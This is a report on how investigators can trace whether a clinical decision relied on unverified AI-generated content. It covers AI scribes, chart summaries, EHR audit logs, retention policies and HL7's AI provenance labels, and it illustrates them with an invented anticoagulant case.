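# Tracking reliance on unverified AI-generated evidence in clinical decisions: provenance and audit trails

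## What has to be shown, and how AI output reaches a clinical decision

Hospitals and general practices use artificial intelligence (AI) to write visit notes, summarize long charts, score a patient's risk of deterioration, mark findings on scans and answer clinical questions. Much of this output ends up in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and in which clinicians write notes and place orders. Other clinicians read the output there and act on it, sometimes years later and in another hospital. Tracking reliance on unverified AI-generated evidence means working backwards from a particular decision to find out whether it depended on AI output that nobody checked.

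The task usually falls to someone after a patient has come to harm: a hospital's safety team, a regulator, an expert for a court. This investigator has the chart, the order that preceded the harm and the recollections of the people involved. Whether the decision rested on unchecked AI output breaks down into four questions, which need different evidence:

1. Did an AI system produce the information? The best evidence dates from the time itself, such as a label on the text, the tool's saved draft or a log entry for that run of the model. Writing style is weak evidence, because clinicians edit drafts and also write from templates.
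2. Did the clinician see it before deciding? Access times can place a document on the clinician's screen before the order. They cannot establish that the clinician read the relevant line.
3. Had anyone independently verified it? Here the investigator needs a source outside the AI output, for instance a laboratory result, and some sign that somebody consulted it.
4. Did it change the decision? This concerns what the clinician would otherwise have done, and no system can record an event that did not happen.

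A doctor can read an AI-written statement without relying on it. If the patient has already told the doctor about a blood thinner, for example, an AI-written line about the drug changes nothing. A decision that depends on an unchecked statement relies on unverified evidence, even if the statement later turns out to be true.

The questions also work better for statements than for omissions. An AI-drafted note can mislead by leaving out an allergy, and a missing sentence has no origin to trace, so the investigator has to compare the whole note with what it should have contained. Such omissions are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note). Omissions made up 23.1% of the failures they verified, and between 54% and 86% of the errors in the earlier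 audits they used for comparison.

### Basic terms

AI output is any text, score, label, image or recommendation that an AI system produces. It remains AI output after a clinician signs it, because the signature adds the clinician's endorsement but does not change the output's origin.

A primary observation is a measurement, image, examination finding or patient statement in its original form, before any system has summarised or interpreted it. Independent verification is a check of a statement against a source that does not derive from the AI output in question. If an AI tool wrote a discharge summary from a clinic note, for example, agreement between the two is worthless as a check.

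Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, what it derives from, and who or what changed it, such as "This sentence comes from the scribe's draft of 3 March." An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what did which action in a system, such as "Dr A opened the note at 14:02 and signed it at 14:03." A hospital can have extensive records of one kind and almost none of the other. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the audit logs of current EHRs do not capture the use of AI models.

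A clinician has relied on an AI output if, without it, they would have decided otherwise or sought other evidence. A doctor who skips a test because the chart seems to settle the matter has relied on the chart, even if the treatment would have been the same. Complete provenance and a complete audit trail would not show this causal link directly, so reliance would still have to be inferred. In other cases, a doctor admits to having acted on a line in the chart, but nobody can reconstruct who or what wrote it.

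### How AI output arrives

Scribe notes are the most visible route by which AI output reaches a clinical decision. The scribe records the conversation, and a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text, drafts a note from the recording or its transcript. The clinician reviews the draft, sometimes edits it, and signs it. The note then appears in the chart as the clinician's own.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor, had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025 (1,744 of 2,784). The count is broad because it includes any hospital whose health system had at least begun to implement one. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. *Clinicians are using AI scribes,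 but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch that more than 40% of Australian doctors use one. In the English health service, 27 scribe products are in use and none is regulated as a medical device, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Patients are not a reliable source of information about whether AI was used in their care. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Some of them had appointments without a scribe, and the poll cannot distinguish them from patients who were not told about one.

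Chart summaries draw on the record instead of the conversation. An LLM reads earlier notes, results and letters and writes a digest, such as an overview before a visit, a handover or the hospital-course section of a discharge summary. The text it reads may include text that another AI tool wrote. TechTarget's *Survey* reports a study of 2,174 US hospitals in which 31.5% had generative AI built into the EHR in 2024. AI functions are also merging, so one tool can supply both the account of the patient and a proposed action. Epic's AI Charting, which the company launched in February 2026 with seven organisations using it, drafts the note and recommends orders, as TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting* describes.

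Scores and image findings come from older kinds of AI. A predictive model might calculate the chance that an inpatient will deteriorate and display a number or raise an alert, while an imaging model might mark a suspected bleed on a scan. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, up from 66% the year before, and that its most common use was predicting inpatients' risks and trajectories. *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes imaging AI as well established, particularly in neurology and breast imaging. A score on a dashboard is easy to recognise as a machine's work, but its origin is no longer obvious once a clinician has typed "high risk of sepsis" into a note.

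Literature tools are separate from the EHR. A doctor types a question into an app or website, and the tool writes an answer. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model is given retrieved documents and writes its answer from them. No part of the exchange has to be recorded in the EHR, so a decision can depend on AI output without any record of it there.

Lastly, AI output reaches clinical decisions through earlier notes. Clinicians copy text forward from these notes, and summarising tools use them as source material, so the clinician who finally acts may never have opened an AI tool. HealthDay (2026) reports that safety researchers worry that later doctors may rely on bad information if clinicians miss errors in scribe notes.

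The best recent comparison across several of these routes comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives these shares of physicians who have incorporated each use into their practice:

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
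| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The use that has grown most need not leave any record in the chart. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. In the survey itself, 72% had incorporated at least one use, and the other 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. All of these figures are self-reports about habits. They measure the share of doctors who use a tool and can't show what share of decisions depend on one.

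### An invented case

The following case is invented and is not based on any real patient, clinician or product. It involves atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. They diagnose atrial fibrillation from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

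1. In March a 72-year-old woman tells her primary-care doctor about occasional palpitations. Her sister has atrial fibrillation, and she wonders aloud whether she might have it too.
2. The practice's AI scribe drafts the note and lists atrial fibrillation under past medical history. The doctor signs the note without editing it.
3. In June a hospital treats her for pneumonia. An AI tool drafts the discharge summary from her chart and repeats atrial fibrillation among her conditions.
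4. In September she goes to an emergency department with dizziness. An AI chart summary shows the emergency doctor a history of atrial fibrillation. The doctor finds no anticoagulant on her medication list, takes this for an oversight and starts one.
5. Nine days later she has a serious bleed.

No ECG from September or earlier showed atrial fibrillation. The emergency doctor had a normal ECG available but saw no conflict, because atrial fibrillation can come and go, and a normal recording does not rule it out.

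The only primary observation behind the diagnosis is a patient's question about herself. The three documents that contain the diagnosis all trace back to that question, so their agreement is not corroboration. These facts show that an AI system produced the diagnosis, that the emergency doctor saw it before ordering the drug, and that nobody had verified it. The doctor very likely relied on it, since dizziness with a normal ECG is no reason to start an anticoagulant. But this is still an inference about what the doctor would have done with a different summary.

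There is evidence for several links in this chain, but its strength varies. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that physicians in a large US hospital system sent about individual scribe notes. The complaints included notes that recorded conditions the patient did not have. The comments can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because 415 of the 470 physicians sent none, and a physician may well correct an error without reporting it.

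Fox and colleagues documented a closely related change, in which a statement keeps its content but its status is misrepresented. Two of the three scribes they tested wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations, by presenting what the patient had described as the clinician's findings. Overall, they counted at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, but that figure depends heavily on how strict the review is. When they gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it upheld 79.0% of suspected errors rather than 9.3%. So their audit is much better evidence for the kinds of error than for how often they occur.

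As for the unedited signature, Healthwatch England heard from several patients who had spotted scribe errors that a health professional had missed. One of these patients, also a healthcare professional, had to point out a misdiagnosis in a summary. Healthwatch England also considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. A tired doctor could have typed the same wrong history in March, in which case it would have been an ordinary charting error up to June, and AI output only from the discharge summary onwards.

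*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested the step from note to summary on 300 hospital admissions from a research database that predates AI scribes. One LLM rewrote a passage in an existing note and then added a diagnosis absent from the record, worded as an open possibility. A second LLM wrote the hospital course from each version. The added diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in 16.1% when it seldom does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

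The models almost always passed the diagnosis on as a possibility, and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Summarising tools of this sort therefore seem to preserve uncertainty when the chart expresses it. In the invented case, the chart already gives the diagnosis as a flat statement, because the scribe filed a question under history. Liu and colleagues did not test flat statements. Models are probably no more likely to drop them than hedged ones, but this is a guess.

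A clinician co-author also reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be possibilities that the record did not support. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt needless tests or a change in treatment. This was one person's prediction, and no doctor in the experiment treated a patient based on a summary.

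## What existing clinical records keep and what they lose

An investigator looking into the invented bleed would start with what any EHR records: signed notes and their earlier versions, timestamped orders, and a log of who opened what. These records are good evidence of who acted and when, but much weaker evidence of whether a doctor or a model wrote a given sentence.

### Signatures, versions and order times

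A signature proves that someone using a particular account accepted a note at a particular time. How reliably the account identifies a person depends on the login method. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish healthcare provider where clinicians open the scribe with a smart card or a government electronic ID, which ties each account to one licensed person. It is much less certain who signed a note on a shared workstation if the last user forgot to log out.

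A signature covers the whole note and looks the same whether the doctor corrected every line or glanced at the first paragraph. In the invented case, the March signature applies to "atrial fibrillation" as much as to the patient's age. Some clinicians describe signing with little review. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit. One commenter warned that signing a note makes the signer responsible for anything the AI invented. Another left most assessments and plans "as AI writes it". Anonymous comments can't establish how common this is, but they are reason enough not to treat a signature as proof of a line-by-line check.

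Version history can reveal more. The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* lists a note's edit history among the underlying data that parties to malpractice cases can use. If a diagnosis is missing from the first version of a note and present in the second, someone added it in between. With a scribe, however, some of the editing happens before the EHR stores any version. Clinicians at the Swedish provider edit the draft in the vendor's application and then transfer it to the EHR. The history there would look the same whether the first version was an untouched draft or one the doctor had spent ten minutes correcting.

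A doctor cannot have based an order on a document they first opened after placing it, so comparing the two times can rule some documents out. Suppose the emergency doctor opened the AI summary at 15:10 and ordered the anticoagulant at 15:22. The summary could have influenced the order, but the times don't show that it did. If the doctor entered atrial fibrillation as the reason on the order form, the investigator also knows which diagnosis the order was based on, but not whether the doctor got it from the AI summary, the June discharge summary or the patient.

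### What access logs can establish

Almost every EHR keeps a log of who used it, when, from where and for what. US certification rules require one, and *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* reports that 96% of hospitals and 80% of private practices with an EHR complied in 2017. Epic stores the log in a table called ACCESS_LOG. According to *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, such logs capture every click that displays or changes patient data.

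The access log records clicks, so an entry proves that the system displayed a document to a logged-in account, but not that the doctor read it. A missing entry can be more informative. If the emergency doctor's account never opened the March note, the doctor almost certainly did not check the diagnosis against it, although a colleague might have had the note open on another screen or read it out over the phone.

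Researchers also infer behaviour from sequences of clicks, using rules they set in advance. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, did this for notes from 14 US emergency departments. They measured editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement after the initial draft to the signature, leaving out any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. They compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's other notes and found a median difference of 0.17 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

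This is a sensible measure of work at the keyboard, but it can miss time spent checking. It leaves out the time a doctor spends reading the draft before touching it, and it counts two minutes of reading without moving the mouse as idle. Sanmark and colleagues also report "editing time", but they count from the first edit to the last, including every pause. Their median was 93 seconds and their mean was 226, a gap they attribute partly to notes that clinicians left open and finished later. Neither version of "editing time" measures how long clinicians spent verifying the draft.

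Validating a rule of this kind requires observing clinicians during the same minutes that the log covers. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, observers timed physicians' activities during a shift, and the researchers then used event logs to estimate EHR work for up to 48 hours afterwards. Because the two sources cover different hours, the observations cannot confirm the log-based estimates. The researchers also dropped one physician's log from the after-hours analysis because the activity was probably unrelated to patient care, an inference that required knowing that this physician had administrative duties.

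The multitasking study added up clicks by clinician and by day, so many misreadings of single clicks may cancel out over thousands of days. An investigator examining one doctor's actions on one afternoon doesn't have that advantage. A rule for interpreting logs that works in one hospital also may not work in another, because log structures differ between vendors and hospitals customise their systems, as *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata* points out.

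### Recordings, transcripts and drafts

The recording behind a scribe note is closer to a primary observation than the transcript or draft. In the invented case, it would show whether the patient reported atrial fibrillation or only wondered about it. A commenter in Atiku and Olakotan's study had a very similar problem. The scribe wrote that the doctor had given a percentage chance of cure, but the doctor found from the recording or transcript that the patient had been speculating.

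Most organisations delete the material that made this discovery possible. They also disagree on its status while it exists. Children's Primary Care Medical Group's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)* says that only the clinician-approved note enters the medical record and that the practice does not give out copies of recordings or transcripts. UCSF Health also refuses patients copies of recordings. The vendor EverHealth, by contrast, tells clinicians that they can share a transcript on request, as they would other records. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* treats how these materials relate to the formal record as an open question, and notes that they could be demanded in a complaint review or malpractice case.

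Retention depends on the customer's settings as well as on the product. Abridge's *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment* refers to a retention period that each organisation configures. Thirty days seems to be a popular choice. UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* and UCHealth's *Automated appointment notes from your provider* give the same period for Abridge recordings as the children's practice does. Insight Health's *Data retention in Aura AI Scribe* lists three retention periods for administrators to choose from and states that the company cannot restore anything afterwards. By default, Athelas deletes nothing until a site asks it to, according to its *Scribe retention policy*. Under Commure's *Data retention policy*, deleting a session only removes it from the user's view, and authorised staff can still retrieve it for legal and audit purposes.

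Clinical staff also can't always see the data that a vendor keeps. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a 90-day limit for keeping audio and transcripts from the company's scribe. But according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025), a nurse can open the transcript of a completed recording for only 48 hours, and the nurse's manager can't open it at all. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives contradictory answers about audio. One states that the company does not retain audio files after processing, and the next states that it retains them for up to 90 days.

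The table adds the figure for UCLA Health from Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*.

| Product or organisation | Material | How long it is available to the vendor or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem (Sanmark and colleagues) | Audio | No lasting storage |
| EverHealth | Audio | Until the clinician finalises the note |
| UCLA Health (Oman Observer) | Audio and transcripts | 14 days |
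| Children's Primary Care Medical Group | Audio and transcripts | 30 days |
| UCSF Health | Recordings | Up to 30 days |
| Insight Health | Scribe encounters | 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Microsoft | Audio, transcripts and flowsheet values | Up to 90 days |
| Athelas | All scribe data | No limit unless the site sets one |
| Commure | Audio, transcripts and generated outputs | 6 years |

In the invented case, the scribe recorded the visit in March and the bleed happened in September. Under any of the retention periods up to 90 days, the recording would have been deleted by the end of June, before the emergency doctor saw the diagnosis. Short retention is tolerable for errors that someone notices at the next appointment, but not for errors that get copied into later notes, because those take months to cause harm.

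The most defensible reason organisations have for deleting recordings and transcripts is privacy, since a recording captures remarks about relatives and other things that no doctor would write down. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reports that NHS England tells organisations they should typically delete audio and transcripts once a verified summary exists, unless they can justify keeping them, for instance to monitor the tool. Another reason is liability, because a transcript that differs from the signed note can create legal exposure, as *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* notes. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that hospitals delete transcripts immediately after finalising notes, primarily from fear of malpractice claims. This account is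 second-hand, and the health systems in the table do not delete transcripts immediately.

Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, object that deleting audio immediately rules out any later check of the transcript. They propose keeping audio for a short period with restricted access, then deleting it and retaining transcripts under pseudonyms for clinical audit. This would make errors easier to trace, but once the audio is deleted, nobody can tell a patient's odd remark from a transcription error. An investigator would also need a way to link a pseudonymous transcript back to the patient.

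The AI's draft tends to disappear too. Majid Afshar, a critical care doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the Oman Observer that the EHR keeps the draft note together with the doctor's edits. According to the article, this means that no raw AI note stays on file long term. Without the original draft, an investigator can't compare the AI's text with the final note to see what the doctor changed.

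Some vendors keep activity records longer than the content. Insight Health destroys encounter data at the end of the chosen retention window but keeps audit metadata, stripped of patient health information, for six years. The metadata might show that a doctor's account used the scribe on a given morning. The draft could not be recovered from it, and linking the entry to a particular patient would probably require matching times against the appointment book.

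Lawyers sometimes recommend separating these records. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah advises putting clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, governing drafts by a retention policy, and filing system logs separately. This keeps the chart tidy for the next doctor, but it hinders investigators unless the separate files are kept as long as the chart and carry an identifier linking them to the note.

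Prompts and model versions are even harder to find. A prompt is the full set of instructions and data that the software sends to the model, which the clinician may never see. Changing the prompt or the model can produce a different note from the same conversation, so anyone trying to reproduce an error later needs to know both. Commure's list of retained data includes audio, transcripts and outputs but no prompts or model versions. Microsoft's list also omits both, though the companies may record them elsewhere. Sanmark and colleagues identify the Swedish product only as version 1.0 to 1.1 over 18 months, and a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's version number. Logs of individual model calls could supply this information, but ordinary EHR audit logs do not, as Noori and colleagues noted.

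### The unedited notes in the Swedish study

The Swedish study is the largest example of how evidence disappears between a scribe and an EHR. Sanmark and colleagues obtained editing data for 376,596 notes that clinicians at Capio, a large healthcare provider, generated with the Tandem scribe between April 2024 and October 2025. The researchers removed 138,196 notes with no recorded edits and 2,247 with editing times over three hours, which left the 236,153 notes cited in the paper's title.

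More than a third of the original 376,596 drafts showed no sign of editing in the scribe. These drafts make up 36.7% of the total, but the paper itself puts the share of unedited notes at approximately 42%, with 42.4% in early use and 41.2% in later use. It does not explain the gap between 36.7% and 42%.

This is not the share of notes that nobody checked. Conversations with users during onboarding suggested at least three explanations: some clinicians transferred the draft as it stood, some transferred it and edited it in the EHR, and some abandoned it and wrote their own note. Even the clinicians who transferred a draft unchanged may have read it carefully and found nothing to correct. Nor is the figure a ceiling on unchecked notes, because a doctor can fix one drug dose and never look at the past medical history. (Whether clinicians' edits catch the errors that matter is a separate question,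 and this study did not assess accuracy.)

Transfer data and EHR logs could have narrowed the possibilities. The scribe logs each transfer to the EHR so that site managers can monitor use, but the researchers did not receive this information for individual notes. They attribute this to a decision about what to extract and consider the link technically recoverable. Transfer data would separate abandoned drafts from notes that reached the chart. EHR logs, which the researchers also could not access, would then show which of the transferred notes clinicians edited later. The remaining notes, transferred and never edited, would still include both read and unread ones. The system imposes a mandatory review period before transfer, but this does not establish that a clinician read the note.

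Some of the paper's authors have ties to Tandem or Capio, although the analyst had none to the vendor. Excluding the unedited notes did not make the product look better. When the researchers counted those notes as zero seconds of editing, the median editing time in the first two months fell from 84 seconds to 20.

Kashiouris and colleagues made a similar exclusion for a different reason. They considered an editing time of zero seconds implausible for a note containing text, so they left such notes out of the relevant analysis. Both choices make sense in studies of workload, but as a result two of the larger datasets on scribe use exclude the notes that an investigator of unchecked AI output would want to examine first.

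### Mixed text and copied text

Even when an EHR records that a doctor used an AI scribe, the record may apply only to the note as a whole. Kashiouris and colleagues used metadata from the health system's data warehouse to classify 315,242 emergency notes as AI-assisted (8.6%) or not. This classification does not separate the AI's sentences from the clinician's within a note. The EHR also counted the characters that clinicians typed, 722 fewer in an AI-assisted note, but the count does not show which parts of the note they typed.

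A note's layout also reveals little about whether AI wrote it. When this health system introduced the scribe, it redesigned three sections of its emergency note to match the AI's output: the history of the present illness, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan. All clinicians received the new template, including those who never used the scribe. A neatly structured history in that system could therefore have come from the scribe or from a clinician filling in the template.

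Structured data can preserve the origin of an entry better than prose. Nurses record pulse, pain scores and similar observations in a flowsheet, a grid with one value per cell. Microsoft tells nurse managers that once a nurse files values from an AI recording, they behave like any other flowsheet value. An auditor can still use the EHR's own functions to display a value's documentation source, because each cell is a separate item to which the system can attach a source. The source isn't shown in normal use, so a doctor who acts on the number would have to look for it.

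The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Ambient Listening* (2025) calls for links from a summary to the original content in the transcript, though it acknowledges that some vendors may not support this. These links help the doctor who reviews the draft that day, but they stop working after the hospital deletes the transcript.

Copying is a more ordinary way to break the connection. Doctors reused old text long before AI scribes existed, and they still do. In the emergency departments, 18.3% of conventional notes contained copied content, compared with 9.4% of AI-assisted ones. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the tool may not have caused the difference. These figures also count old text copied into AI-assisted notes, but tracing the danger in the invented case would require counting AI text copied out of them. A clinician who pastes a scribe's paragraph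 into a new note signs it under a new date, and a later reader sees it as a colleague's new entry.

Abridge, an AI scribe vendor, cannot reassign a recording that a clinician made under the wrong patient's appointment, so its help page tells the clinician to copy the complete note into the correct patient's chart. This is right for the patient's care, but it leaves AI text in that chart without an associated recording. The recording stays under the other patient's appointment until the retention period ends. An investigator who searched the scribe's data under the correct patient's name might conclude that the doctor had typed the note.

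A label attached to the text could prevent some of these losses if the receiving system kept it, but ordinary copy and paste does not guarantee that the label will be preserved.

### Tools outside the EHR

Hospitals often don't know which tools their clinicians use. Physicians Practice (2026) describes AI scribes that arrived in a practice because one physician tried a product, liked it and told a partner, before administrators had finished vetting it. The vendor then holds the audio, interim transcript, draft and metadata from each visit, and nobody at the practice may have asked how long it keeps them.

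Unapproved use is common enough to have prompted a national warning in England. Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software* reports that NHS England told general practitioners and hospitals to stop using AI scribes that fall short of its standards, and that many suppliers were selling such products to doctors. The warning does not give the number of users. The AMA's own survey of US physicians does not either, although its figures for AI summaries of medical research show that the opportunity for unapproved use is widespread. Those figures do not separate summaries obtained from approved products from those obtained from public chatbots on personal phones.

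The EHR may not show that a doctor used an AI tool. If the doctor pastes the tool's answer into a note, the EHR attributes it to the doctor's account. Any surviving evidence of the tool is in its account history, in the hospital's network logs if the device was on the hospital's network, or in the doctor's memory. An investigator has to know about the tool before asking for its history, and the person most likely to know is the doctor whose decision is under review.

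If the emergency doctor in the invented case had typed the patient's symptoms and the supposed diagnosis into a chatbot before ordering the anticoagulant, the access log would still show only the AI summary at 15:10 and the order at 15:22. It would not show whether the doctor spent the twelve minutes in between using the chatbot or at the bedside.

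## Labels and provenance records for AI-generated data

When software saves an AI-written diagnosis, it still has the model's name, the prompt and the source material. If it stored these with the diagnosis, an investigator would not have to reconstruct them months later from access logs and whatever the vendor has kept. HL7 International, which publishes widely used health data standards, is writing a guide to how software can do this in FHIR, its standard for representing and exchanging health data. FHIR represents the data as small structured records called resources, such as a laboratory result or a diagnosis.

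HL7 put its guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* to a ballot in January 2026 and has revised it since. The current text is a working build marked 1.0.0 STU 1 ("standard for trial use"). Each page carries a notice that the build is not an authorized publication and changes regularly. The *About* page lists a component built on 28 October 2026, so the text is at least that recent.

### The label, the Device and the Provenance

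The label is a short code, AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Every FHIR resource has a slot for security labels in its metadata, and software that uses AI to produce or change the resource puts the code there. HL7's *Requirements* makes this mandatory even if AI wrote only one element of the resource. Other software can check the slot without knowing the resource's type or running a second query, so an EHR could display a marker beside every diagnosis that involved AI.

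Software can also label individual elements. In one of HL7's examples, AI wrote only the conclusion of a diagnostic report and the matching diagnosis code. The software attaches AIAST to those two elements and to the resource as a whole, and adds another code that indicates to other systems that the resource contains labeled elements.

However, an element is a field, which can contain a lot of text. If the history section of a visit note is one block of prose, the label covers both the scribe's sentences and the doctor's corrections.

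The Device resource identifies the AI system, since FHIR counts software as a device. It has fields for the manufacturer, model number and version, and can link to a model card, which describes the model and its training data.

The Provenance resource connects the Device to a particular output. Its main fields are:

- `target`: the resources that the AI created or changed.
- `agent`: who or what took part, such as the AI Device and a human verifier.
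- `entity`: the inputs, such as the prompt, earlier notes and laboratory results.
- `occurred`: when the system used the AI.

This structure comes from PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013 as a general model for describing the history of data. PROV covers entities (such as documents), the activities that use and produce them, and the agents responsible. In the invented case, the March recording and the March note are entities, drafting the note is an activity, and the scribe and the doctor are agents. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a contributor to the guide, describes FHIR's Provenance as a derivative of PROV, reworked to fit HL7's resources.

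### A small example

HL7's *Provenance of AI authored Lab Observation* is a sample record for a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood. It contains little more than this:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `target` | Observation/f206 | The blood culture result |
| `reason` | AIAST | AI was involved |
| `activity` | Create | The AI made a new resource |
| `agent` (author) | Device/TheAI | The AI system |
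| `agent` (verifier) | A practitioner | The person who reviewed the result |
| `occurredPeriod` | From 6 June 2017 | When the activity took place |
| `recorded` | 9 June 2016 | When the system made this record |

An investigator would learn from this record that an AI system wrote the result and that a particular practitioner is listed as its verifier, which is much more than a signature would show. But no field shows what the practitioner compared the result with, or when. The dates are also impossible, because the system is listed as recording the activity almost a year before it began. This is only a slip in a made-up example, but it shows that a record can have the right format and still be wrong.

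The blood culture record lists no inputs. In another example, an AI system converts a PDF of laboratory results into structured data, and HL7's *Provenance of AI Generated Lab Results* names the PDF as the source. An investigator can therefore open the PDF and compare its numbers with those in the chart. A fuller example from HL7 lists a patient summary and a laboratory result as sources, along with an AI author and a human verifier.

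It is less clear whether anyone checked the data from the PDF. HL7's *Artifacts Summary* describes the data as verified by a human, but the record in the ballot version names only the AI. The summary comes from a later copy of the guide, so HL7 may have added a verifier after the ballot. In a hospital, a mismatch like this would leave an investigator unsure whether anyone had compared the chart with the PDF.

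### Searching for the output of a faulty model

Suppose the practice in the invented case learns in October that its scribe has been turning patients' questions into diagnoses. HL7's *Use Cases* explains how to find the affected entries:

1. Search for every Provenance record that names the scribe as an agent: `GET /Provenance?agent=Device/TheAI`.
2. Follow the `target` of each record to the resource that the scribe created or changed.
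3. Have someone review those resources. Their presence on the list does not mean that they are wrong.

The search for a faulty input works the same way. If the PDF turns out to belong to another patient, `GET /Provenance?entity=DocumentReference/Lab-Results-PDF` finds the records that list it as an input, and these lead to the resulting data. A faulty prompt can be harder to trace, because this kind of search does not find prompts that software has stored inside the Provenance record instead of as separate resources.

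The results depend on how carefully the practice has described its tools. HL7 recommends a new Device for each new configuration of software, model or prompt. A practice that used a single Device called "AI scribe" for two years would get two years of notes back and could not tell which came from the faulty version. The practice may not know when the vendor changed the model, as the Swedish study's vague version numbers suggest.

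The search by model also returns only what that model generated. It would find the March note but not the June discharge summary, because a different tool generated the summary at a different hospital. To find the summary, someone at that hospital would have to search its records for outputs that used the March note as an input. They would then have to repeat the search to find anything derived from the summary.

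### What the label does not record

The AIAST code gives the same label to an untouched AI draft and a doctor's own note with one AI-suggested phrase. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* describes an early aim to distinguish data that AI wrote, data that AI recommended and a human approved, and data that a human wrote with some help from AI. HL7's *General Guidance*, from the January ballot, acknowledges that AIAST does not indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output, and it set up a list of experimental codes to address gaps like this. According to the change log, HL7 has since removed those codes.

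HL7 defines AI as any computer-based logic that handles health data in a way that might affect confidence in the data. The definition covers LLMs and image classifiers, and arguably simple risk calculators too. This breadth will make the AI label less useful as AI becomes more common. In a practice where an AI scribe drafts every note, every note would carry the label, and doctors would have little reason to look at it.

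The same problem affects filtering, one of the uses HL7 proposes for the label. A tool that recommends drugs could exclude AI-labelled data. In the invented case, this would have excluded the false diagnosis, but also every correct diagnosis the scribe had entered.

The details that would separate these cases belong in the Provenance record, which is optional. HL7 warns that an empty search result means only that nobody recorded the details, so AI may still have been involved. It leaves hospitals to require Provenance in their own policies if they want to trace a model's output. Even a Provenance record that conforms to the guide can be sparse. HL7's ballot version requires the record to name at least one AI Device but makes the inputs optional, so a scribe's record could identify the scribe and omit the transcript.

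The verifier field also needs caution because the guide sets no minimum amount of checking, so software could enter whoever signs the note. In the invented case, the March doctor might then be listed as verifying a diagnosis they never looked at. A reviewer also does not have to be human. HL7 mentions that a hospital might record automated checking systems as reviewers, although the guide does not cover this in detail.

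Imaging standards have more explicit markers. DICOM, the standard for medical images, has a format for outlines of organs and lesions, with a field that records whether an outline is manual, semi-automatic or automatic. For the last two, the software must name the algorithm. DICOM's structured reports, which contain measurements and findings, have a flag for "verified" or "unverified", and a verified report must name the person who vouches for it. The AI Results profile from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that publishes rules for applying such standards, uses these formats for the findings of imaging AI. The flag records verification, which AIAST does not, but it shows only that someone accepted the finding. If a doctor retypes the finding into a note, the flag stays in the imaging system.

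### The appointment example

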